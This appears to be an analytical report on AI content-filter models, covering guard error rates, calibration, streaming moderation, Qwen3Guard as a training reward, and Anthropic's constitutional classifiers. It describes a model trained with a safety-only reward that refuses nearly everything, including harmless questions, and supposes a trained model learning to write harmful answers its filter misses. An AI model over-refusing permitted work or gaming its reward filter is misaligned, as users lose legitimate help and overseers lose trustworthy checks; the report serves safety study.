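Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with six general-purpose models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The test used about 200 texts from each of six public collections, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each guard received the texts in its usual format, while the general-purpose models all received the same instruction to choose between (A) flag and (B) do not flag. (A seventh collection, on everyday morality, was only for the general-purpose models.)

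The table shows error rates averaged over the six collections. The last column shows precision, calculated with the formula from the first section and assuming that 0.5% of a service's answers are bad.

| | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision at a base rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 6.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
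| Aegis 7B (Nvidia) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Average general-purpose model | 32.9% | 18.2% | 1.2% |

At these error rates, more than nine in ten flags from any of the models would be wrong. Real services would probably see fewer false alarms, because some of the collections deliberately include harmless texts that look harmful.

WildGuard catches far more harmful texts than Llama Guard 3, but also raises nearly three times as many false alarms. To choose between them, an operator has to decide how many wrongly blocked answers are as bad as one missed answer. If that number is λ, Hu's formula for the expected cost is:

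cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate + base rate × λ × miss rate

At a base rate of 0.5%, WildGuard is the better choice only if λ is above 70. At 8%, the share of requests that *PreAct-Bench* estimates are malicious, it is better if λ is above 4. An operator could therefore reasonably use WildGuard to check questions and Llama Guard 3 to check answers.

However, the test measures performance on questions more than on answers. BeaverTails is the only one of the six collections that Hu lists as pairs of questions and replies. XSTest and the WildGuard collection contain questions, ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people, and Aegis and ToxiChat contain user messages or dialogue. The WildGuard and Aegis models also had an advantage on the collections that share their names, because their training data overlapped with those collections.

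WildGuard's lead seems to hold for replies. In Sai's comparison, its average F1 was 81.0%, ahead of Llama Guard 3 at 71.2% and ShieldGemma 9B at 57.6%. Excluding WildGuard's own collection would raise its average to 82.4% and leave Llama Guard 3's at 71.2%.

The average for general-purpose models is misleading because one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged more than 80% of the harmless texts. Without it, the average false positive rate would be 23% and the average miss rate 20%. Much of the problem came from how Hu posed the question. Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" reduced Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 33%. An operator who uses a general-purpose model as a filter should try several versions of the instruction before judging the model.

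### A policy the guard did not learn

Roblox tested several guards on its own rules. Its staff got 2,872 replies from a chatbot, and policy experts judged that 892 broke one of 23 types of rule.

| Model | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| NemoGuard (Nvidia) | 23.6% |
| BingoGuard (Salesforce) | 25.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Roblox Guard | 79.6% |

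A filter that blocked every reply would have scored 47%, with a precision of 31% and a catch rate of 100%. Four of the guards scored lower. Llama Guard 3 must have caught only about 2% of the violations, unless its flags were wrong more often than random flags would be.

Roblox's unusual rules, such as those on political figures and on directing users to other platforms, can't be the whole explanation. Terrorism and hate speech, which general guards normally cover, made up 175 of the violations, and a guard that caught only these would have scored 33%. Roblox may be stricter than other companies within the familiar categories, or the test's format may not have suited some guards. Scores for each category would help distinguish these explanations, but Nandwana and colleagues report only the totals.

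Roblox Guard did best largely because the company trained it for these rules. Of its 384,000 training examples, about 174,000 came from having a language model read Roblox's policy and write test cases for it. Without those examples, the guard's F1 was 20.3%. This result is better evidence for training a guard on the policy it will enforce than for Nandwana and colleagues' claim that their model adapts to unfamiliar policies. GPT-4o's 66.3% is better evidence about adapting to a new policy, because it is a general-purpose model that Roblox did not train.

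### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Paul Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest, a set of 450 questions, to measure how often chatbots refuse safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. It can test filters too. The set includes dangerous questions as well, so a model can't do well by allowing everything. In Hu's test, five of the six general-purpose models caught every dangerous XSTest question, but they also flagged between 21% and 97% of the safe ones.

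Lek's team tested guards on PHTest, a similar collection of harmless questions such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of them, Llama Guard 4 flagged 7% and WildGuard flagged 23%. The larger version of Granite Guardian flagged 27% and the smaller one flagged 72%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but it also missed so many harmful texts in other tests that its average F1 was 36%.

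One cause is that guards rely too heavily on single phrases. When Lek and colleagues showed guards XSTest questions a little at a time, the score often jumped from low to almost certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. In one example, moving that phrase, "credit card details", elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict.

An output filter usually receives the question along with the reply, so alarming words in the question can affect its judgement of a harmless reply. Lek and colleagues found that the question changed WildGuard's verdict on the reply in about 30% of cases. A filter with this weakness might block a refusal because the user asked for something dangerous. Better safety training would make this mistake more common, since the main model would refuse more often. Filters that use separate instructions for judging questions and replies largely avoid the problem.

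### Confidence scores

Researchers use the expected calibration error to measure how well a guard's scores are calibrated. They group a model's verdicts by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps. In Hu's test, the error was 9 percentage points for WildGuard, 16 for Llama Guard 3, 18 for ShieldGemma and 21 for the average general-purpose model.

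Confident mistakes cause the most trouble. If a harmless answer gets a harm score of 0.97, a filter with its threshold raised to 0.95 still blocks it, and a reviewer who sees only uncertain cases never finds it. Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were among the most accurate guards but had less reliable confidence scores. The researchers were promoting a rival guard with better calibration, but Hu's figures also show that guards can be both accurate and overconfident.

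Hu reduced the overconfidence of the general-purpose models with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant, T:

new log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score)) / T

The best T for Llama-3.1-8B was about 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Across the six models, the method cut the calibration error to between a sixth and just over a third of its original value. It does not change how the texts rank or which ones score above 0.5, so the model makes as many mistakes as before. Hu chose T on a set of texts that was about half harmful, so the operator still has to correct the scores for the base rate, as with Perspective.

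Even badly calibrated scores can help an operator decide what to send to human reviewers. When Hu set aside the 20% of texts on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 13.6% on all the texts to 7.3% on the rest. The same step reduced OLMo-2-7B's error rate only from 32.2% to 29.0%, because that model was confident in many of its wrong answers.

The usual threshold of 0.5 can also make a guard look worse than it is. In Lek's tests, the smallest ShieldGemma was fairly good at scoring harmful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the harmful texts scored below 0.5. A lower threshold would catch many of them. The threshold may also explain part of ShieldGemma 9B's 50.2% miss rate, which Hu attributes to the model's narrow policy.

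ShieldGemma's results vary widely between papers. On BeaverTails, the 9-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 23% in Suleymanov's paper, 64% in Sai's and 69% in Lek's, while Llama Guard 3 has 68% in all three. Differences in the instructions, threshold and sample of texts probably account for most of the variation. An operator should therefore test a guard in the exact configuration that will be deployed.

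### Other languages

Most of these error rates come from English text. Hu tested only English, and Sai and colleagues leave other languages to future work. Guards probably do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, because they may miss slang, indirect insults or local references. Several teams have built guards for languages other than English, including TWGuard and PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages.

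A guard that has a low miss rate in English may still have a high one in Thai. An operator could translate a labelled set of English answers and compare the guard's error rates on both versions, much as Nogara and colleagues did with Perspective. But translation tends to replace slang with standard language, so the operator also needs examples that native speakers have written and labelled.

### General-purpose models as guards

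Large general-purpose models can match specialised guards. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both on users' requests in text, images, audio and video. Their main score combines how well a model catches harmful requests, lets harmless ones through and ignores misleading surface features. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 91.9 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.6, compared with 86.0 for OmniGuard-7B, the best guard released by other researchers. Small general-purpose models did much worse, with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scoring 32.3.

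Wang and colleagues did not test replies or include Llama Guard. Sai's results for replies were the opposite of Wang's, with GPT-4o averaging an F1 of 65.9% and WildGuard 81.0%. But when Nandwana and colleagues tested both models on replies from BeaverTails, the scores were much closer, at 83.8% for GPT-4o and 84.4% for WildGuard. On HarmBench, another collection, GPT-4o scored 56% in Sai's comparison and 84% in Nandwana's.

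The instructions may explain much of this difference. In Suleymanov's tests, Llama-3-70B had an average F1 of 43% with a simple instruction and 84%, the same as WildGuard, with one that asked it to reason first. A general-purpose model may therefore score poorly because of a poor prompt, whereas a specialised guard comes with a prompt format that its developers trained it to use.

Specialised guards are also much smaller than large general-purpose models. MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, about 44 times as many as OmniGuard-7B. For a policy close to the standard categories, WildGuard or Llama Guard is likely to be better value. A large general-purpose model makes more sense for an operator with unusual rules and too little data to train a guard, since GPT-4o beat every guard on Roblox's test except the one Roblox had trained itself.

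## Qwen3Guard, a filter that reads text as it is written and also trains the model

Llama Guard and most similar models check an answer only after the main model has finished writing it. Many chatbots stream their answers, so their operators must either make users wait for the check or show text immediately and sometimes withdraw it after users have read it. In 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that includes a version that checks each token as it arrives. Alibaba has also used another version to train a chatbot to answer more safely.

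### Delay and exposure

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 500 tokens. If the filter waits for the whole answer, the user looks at an empty screen for 10 seconds. If the service holds back only the latest 100 tokens, the first words appear after two seconds and the rest follow at normal speed. In general:

delay in seconds = tokens held back / tokens written per second

tokens exposed = detection lag − tokens held back

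The detection lag is the number of tokens the model writes between the start of a bad passage and the filter's flag. The user sees the part of the passage equal to the lag minus the number of tokens held back, or none of it if the result is negative. With 100 tokens held back, a lag of 60 tokens means the user sees none of the passage, while a lag of 150 means the user sees 50 tokens.

Microsoft lets customers of its Azure OpenAI service choose between the two approaches. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that, by default, the service buffers text, checks it and releases it in chunks, so the user sees only text that has passed. In asynchronous mode, the user sees each token immediately while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the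 offending text. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing in the example above.

One of Microsoft's sample responses shows the delay. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words start to appear one token at a time. The flag for protected material arrives later and covers 991 characters.

Stopping the stream doesn't remove text already on the screen. The operator's own software has to do that, and Microsoft advises customers to choose asynchronous mode only if they can remove the text. It suggests asynchronous mode for internal development tools and writing assistants, and the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries.

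Withdrawal can work well when the model writes faster than the user reads. Suppose a bad passage starts at token 100, around the 75th word, and the flag arrives 250 tokens later, seven seconds after the answer began. A user who reads four words a second has read only 28 words by then. But if the bad passage is the opening sentence, the user has already read it. Withdrawal also comes too late for any program that acts on the text as soon as it arrives.

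Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same choice. Its asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, presumably because the user may see the text before it has been checked. For Bedrock's agents, the default is one check every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. At that interval, a 2,000-character answer would need 40 checks. Checking every 500 characters would reduce that to four, but the text would arrive in larger chunks.

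In 2023, Microsoft offered asynchronous mode only to approved customers because harmful text might reach users. The mode is now open to all customers. Some developers choose it for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, repeats users' advice to switch to asynchronous filtering when text arrives slowly and in big chunks. Developers who switch lose the guarantee that users see only checked text.

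### Two versions of Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes both versions of the guard. Each is free to download in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Generative Qwen3Guard judges finished text much as Llama Guard does. When judging an answer, it also labels whether the main model refused the request.

Stream Qwen3Guard classifies text without generating any. It is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers, called heads, attached to its last layer, one for the user's question and one for the answer. After each new token of the answer, the guard computes a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the answer head turns them into probabilities for each safety label and category. This resembles an activation probe, but the numbers come from the guard rather than the model it guards, so the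 operator still has to run a second model.

An operator could run the generative version on unfinished answers, but it would have to reread the answer from the beginning at every check. If it checks a 512-token answer every 32 tokens, it makes 16 checks and reads 32 + 64 + … + 512 = 4,352 tokens. The streaming version reads each of the 512 tokens once. Servers can often reuse the computation for text they have already processed, which would reduce the difference.

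To train the streaming version, the team had to find the point in each bad answer where the harm begins. It cut the answer off after each token, had several language models complete it, and had Generative Qwen3Guard judge the results. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the completed answers were judged unsafe or controversial (a middle label). But after a dangerous question, even a harmless opening such as "Here are" may lead to a bad answer most of the time, so a larger model, Qwen3-235B, also judged only the text up to that token. The first token that met both conditions marked the start of the harm, and every later token got the same label.

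Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token of a good answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged. In its tests, the team therefore counted an answer as flagged only if the guard flagged two tokens in a row, which would cut that chance to about 0.05%. The real benefit is smaller because mistakes on neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated.

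### The "controversial" label

Both versions have a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. It is for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. The operator treats such text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

The team created the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. It had noticed that a guard trained on a larger share of safe examples became more permissive. It split its training data of about 1.19 million examples in half, trained a strict guard and a loose guard on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and had them label the other half. Texts on which the strict and loose guards disagreed were labelled controversial. The Qwen3Guard report gives contradictory accounts of which mix produced the strict guard. The label therefore marks text near Alibaba's own boundary between safe and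 unsafe, which may not be the text an operator's users or lawyers would disagree about.

The choice of mode affects scores most clearly on questions. On ToxicChat, whose labels are permissive, the largest generative version has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels are stricter, it scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. The modes score similarly on answers, averaging 83.6% in strict mode and 82.4% in loose mode across seven English datasets. They can still behave differently despite these close averages, because strict mode flags more text and loose mode misses more.

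Loose mode needs particular care outside English. On a multilingual set of toxic prompts, switching the largest version from strict to loose lowered its F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English, but from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic.

### Accuracy and the cost of judging early

The table gives average F1 scores for judging answers. The last column covers a test in 17 languages, including English and Chinese.

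| Model | English | Chinese | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.7% | 62.2% | 65.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 79.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 74.0% | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| Generative Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 82.0% | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| Generative Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.9% | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 79.2% | 81.9% | 70.6% |
| Stream Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.1% | 85.0% | 75.8% |

The streaming version scores 1.8 to 3.6 points lower than the generative version of the same size. Some loss is unavoidable, because the streaming version has to classify a passage before the rest of the answer is written. A chatbot may quote an insult to explain why it is offensive, but the filter may stop the answer before the explanation appears.

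The smallest version of Generative Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores higher than WildGuard on all three averages, even though WildGuard is more than ten times its size.

Zhao and colleagues make their guards look somewhat better than an operator should expect. For each test, their averages use whichever mode scored higher. On English questions, the largest generative version averages 90.0% this way, but either mode alone averages about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%. On English answers, the largest version leads in both modes. The Chinese average includes a set of politically sensitive texts that Alibaba built, on which no rival scored above 47%. Without that set, the largest version's lead over the best rival on Chinese answers shrinks from 24 points to 10.

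The team also measured how quickly the streaming version flags harm. People marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers, and in nearly 86% of them the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, so holding back 30 tokens, a delay of 0.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second, would hide most such passages completely. In the other 14%, the guard flagged a different sentence or none. Ordinary answers are probably harder to classify, because the team excluded answers its annotators disagreed on.

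The guard was slower to detect harm in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 569 examples with such reasoning, it detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The team attributes this to the informal, unstructured style of the text.

*SentGuard* (2026), a study of streaming moderation, argues for checking whole sentences because single tokens give the guard only fragments to judge. An answer about wedding photography might contain the words "shoot the bride", which look alarming until "against a plain background" follows. SentGuard holds text in a buffer and judges it one sentence at a time, which would add about half a second for a 27-token sentence. Its developers report that it detects unsafe text earlier than existing guards and still judges full answers well. This is their own assessment, and they also built a dataset for training and testing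 such guards.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead tries to forecast harm while the model is still writing. It compares its method with earlier guards using their published scores, so small differences are hard to interpret.

### Deleting a passage and trying again

Stopping an answer halfway leaves the user with a fragment. Zhao and colleagues also tested the streaming version in CARE, a system that instead deletes the flagged passage and steers the model towards a safer one. They used a buffer of 40 tokens and allowed up to five retries.

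The main model tested was Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba chatbot that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The test questions came from WildJailbreak, a collection of mostly harmful requests. When the model answered directly, CARE raised the share of answers that Qwen3-235B judged safe from 47.5% to 85.7%. With written reasoning, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%. Deleting and rewriting made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it, or 1.4 and 2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The same judge gave the answers higher marks for quality, so users were not simply getting more stock refusals.

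### The filter as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zhao and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter generative guard to reward Qwen3-4B for safe answers.

The first reward tried was based only on safety. An answer earned 1 if the guard judged both the reasoning and the final text safe, and 0 if it judged either one unsafe or controversial. The model learned to refuse nearly everything. If p is the probability that the guard flags an attempted answer, attempting one earns 1 − p on average, while a refusal earns 1, so even a small risk of a flag makes refusing the better choice. The training questions also came entirely from harmful categories, so the model never lost anything by refusing a harmless one.

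The second reward combines safety with helpfulness. Another model gives each answer a helpfulness score, h, and the guard determines how much of it counts:

- If the guard judges the reasoning or the answer unsafe, the reward is h or −10, whichever is lower.
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is h or −5, whichever is lower.
- Otherwise, the reward is h.

Suppose a helpful answer has an h of 3 and a polite refusal an h of 1. The helpful answer earns 3 if the guard passes it and −10 if it doesn't, while the refusal earns −5. Attempting an answer is worthwhile if:

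3 × (1 − p) − 10 × p > −5

This is true when p is below about 62%. The combined reward therefore encourages the model to look for a safe way to help, but also to take considerable risks. An operator who wanted a more cautious model could make the −10 more negative.

The table shows the results when Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning. The team used two other models as judges so that Qwen3-4B couldn't score well just by exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes. The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a general test of answer quality.

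| Qwen3-4B | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Combined reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The test had 2,000 harmful questions and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, the model trained only for safety must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones. The model trained with the combined reward refused less often than the original, even though nearly all the questions were harmful. In one example, a user asks how to disguise an attack as an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original model invents a detailed method, while the trained one gives advice on motive, suspense and misleading clues.

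The combined reward had similar effects when the model wrote out its reasoning. The share of answers that Qwen3-235B classified as safe rose from 43.8% to 83.4%, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 13.7% to 16.6%. But accuracy on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its general abilities, which is generous given this drop. Some of the drop may be due to chance, but they give no margins of error to check this against.

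### When the same filter trains and guards the model

An operator could train a model with Qwen3Guard and then also use it to filter the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues tested the two uses only separately, each on the original Qwen3-4B, so their results do not show how much protection the filter would add to a trained model. When the model answered without written reasoning, the two uses worked about equally well, with 86.5% of answers safe after training and 85.7% safe with CARE filtering, according to Qwen3-235B. With reasoning, training did better, at 83.4% compared with 72.0%.

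A filter will probably catch a smaller share of bad answers than its usual accuracy suggests when the model was trained with that filter as the reward. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are bad, and the filter catches 900 of them. Suppose training then removes 95% of the bad answers the filter recognises, leaving 45, but none of the 100 it misses. The trained model gives 145 bad answers and the filter catches 45, so its catch rate has dropped from 90% to 31%. Users still see 100 bad answers, the same number as before training. A different filter that caught 90% of the remaining bad answers would let through only about 15.

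The outcome could also be worse, because a bad answer that the filter misses gets the same reward as a good one with the same helpfulness score. Training may therefore lead the model to write more of these bad answers. If one in ten of the 855 bad answers that training removed were replaced by one the filter misses, users would see about 186 bad answers instead of 100. This example is hypothetical, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether anything similar happened.

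The two judges disagree about how many answers are unsafe after training with the combined reward. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe, and WildGuard only 1.9%. This may be simply because Qwen3-235B is the stricter judge, as it was before training, when the figures were 52.5% and 35.3%. But the trained model may instead have learned to write harmful answers that guard models tend to miss. To settle this, people would have to label the disputed answers. Comparing their labels with Qwen3Guard's own verdicts would show whether it also misses harmful answers.

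Switching from one version of Qwen3Guard to the other would probably not help much. The generative version's verdicts helped determine where harm begins in the streaming version's training data, so the streaming version may have learned some of the same mistakes. The team also used the 4-billion-parameter guard to train Qwen3-4B, the same model the guard started from. The judging was not fully independent either, because a version of Qwen3-235B had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

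The guard's false positives can also carry over into the model it trains. Zhao and colleagues warn that Qwen3Guard may flag too much text from certain demographic, linguistic or cultural groups. If it penalises harmless answers about a group during training, the main model will probably learn to avoid such answers. Switching the filter to loose mode later won't bring them back, because the main model no longer writes them.

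Researchers also use Qwen3Guard to grade other models. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models that handle text and images, uses the 8-billion-parameter generative version as its safety judge. A developer who trained, filtered and graded a model with this one guard would have the same kind of circular test as with Perspective API. An operator who trains with Qwen3Guard should therefore filter with a guard from another developer and have people check a sample of the answers that both guards let through.

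## Claude Fable 5, classifiers that hand a request to a weaker model

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its most prominent filters screen for assistance with cyberattacks and dangerous biology rather than for rudeness. They are a useful case because Anthropic and its critics have published unusually detailed accounts of how the filters work and what they get wrong. When these filters flag something, they usually hand the request to a weaker model, whereas the CARE system built on Qwen3Guard deletes the flagged passage and lets the same model try again.

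### Training a classifier from a written constitution

The filters derive from a design that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developer first writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not produce. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. The developer then trains the classifiers on many examples that language models generate from these rules. Sharma's team also added many harmless questions and answers to the training data to reduce false positives.

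Llama Guard receives its policy as input at every check, while a constitutional classifier learns its policy in training. To change what a constitutional classifier blocks, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other checked only the answer, as the model wrote it. Together they increased the compute used by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

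### Reading the answer together with the question

Some answers are ambiguous without the question. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the conversation. It checks the user's message first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it.

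The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now read the answers. To save money, the team put a smaller classifier in front of it, which screened all traffic and passed on about 10% for the larger one to judge. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about 0.33, and running the large one on 10% of exchanges adds an average of 0.10. The total is 0.43 units, 77% of it for screening.

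Screening with an activation probe takes almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Their probe reads activations from every layer of the main model, which worked better than reading only some layers.

The training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. The team avoided this by giving each token a different weight in training:

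weight of a token = exp(s) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens in the exchange

Here s is the probe's log-odds of harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. A token with an s of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with an s of −3, so the harmless opening of a dangerous answer has little effect. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one flag can stop the answer. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from triggering a flag, much like Qwen3Guard's rule that two tokens in a row must look bad.

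In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe's score still counts after escalation:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe's log-odds + 0.45 × classifier's log-odds

Suppose the probe scores an exchange at 0.90 and the classifier scores it at 0.20. Their log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, and the formula combines them into 0.58, which is a score of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would block the exchange. It would allow the exchange only if the classifier's score were below about 0.06. Combining the two worked better than either alone because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

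Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025. In this shadow deployment, the system judged real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with the earlier designs.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
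|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in computation by comparing the last design with the most computationally demanding of the four, which runs the exchange classifier on all traffic. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier would by itself cut that classifier's computation about 18-fold, and most of the remaining reduction probably comes from building it on a newer, more efficient model. Anthropic says the last design uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

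Paid testers also tried to get past each design. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. At the 2025 rate, they would have found about 3.7 in that many attempts. The result is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to measure the improvement precisely.

### Why a refusal rate is not a false positive rate

The figure of 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged, including those it was right to flag. The false positive rate counts only harmless requests. The two are related as follows:

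refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If a filter flags 500 of a million requests, its refusal rate is 0.05%, however many of those flags are correct. If 100 of the requests were harmful and the filter caught 90 of them, the other 410 flags were wrong, so the false positive rate would be 0.041% and the precision only 18%. If 500 requests were harmful and the filter caught 450, only 50 flags were wrong, for a false positive rate of 0.005% and a precision of 90%. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate. Anthropic's blog post describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries.

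The rate in one field can also be much higher than the average over all traffic. If 10,000 of the million requests are harmless questions about biology and chemistry, and these account for all 500 flags, then 5% of those questions get blocked. A pattern like this is plausible because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

Anthropic also claims in its post that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the new system's 0.050% is 32% lower than that. The new system refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The systems ran on different models at different times, so small differences in refusals mean little, but the reduction in computing is much clearer.

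### A wide safety margin at launch

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public and has added filters. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those filters removed and is for a small number of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows why the company treated them differently. When tested on exploiting known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model. Sending a dangerous request to Opus 4.8 therefore removes much of the danger, and a user whose harmless request triggers the filter still gets a competent answer.

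The cyber filter uses the design described above, a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic trained it on examples of forbidden exchanges, with extra weight on tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose which requests to block. It places requests on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as searching for security flaws, in between. The filter blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, plus a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology and chemistry, it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked suspicious.

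Such a policy makes false positives harder to define. When a student asks how a cell copies its DNA and the classifier hands the question to Opus 4.8, it has applied the policy correctly. But the question is harmless, and Anthropic counts such cases as false positives. A more accurate classifier would still hand off the student's question unless Anthropic also narrowed the policy.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its later posts on the safeguards, on 30 June and 7 August, don't update this overall figure. The figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. In practice flags cluster by topic, so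 at launch a biologist might have triggered the filter in nearly every session and a novelist in almost none.

Company benchmarks triggered the filters more often than the average user did. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallback to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Testers then had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score, which would measure the service customers buy, or exclude them, which would come closer to measuring the model itself.

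### Complaints about false positives, and Anthropic's reasons

At launch, Anthropic said it expected the filters to annoy people. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a few weeks earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

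Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a less precise biology filter mainly to avoid a delay. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have held back the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. The company's other reason was that a single missed request could be catastrophic. Legitimate and dangerous work can also look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

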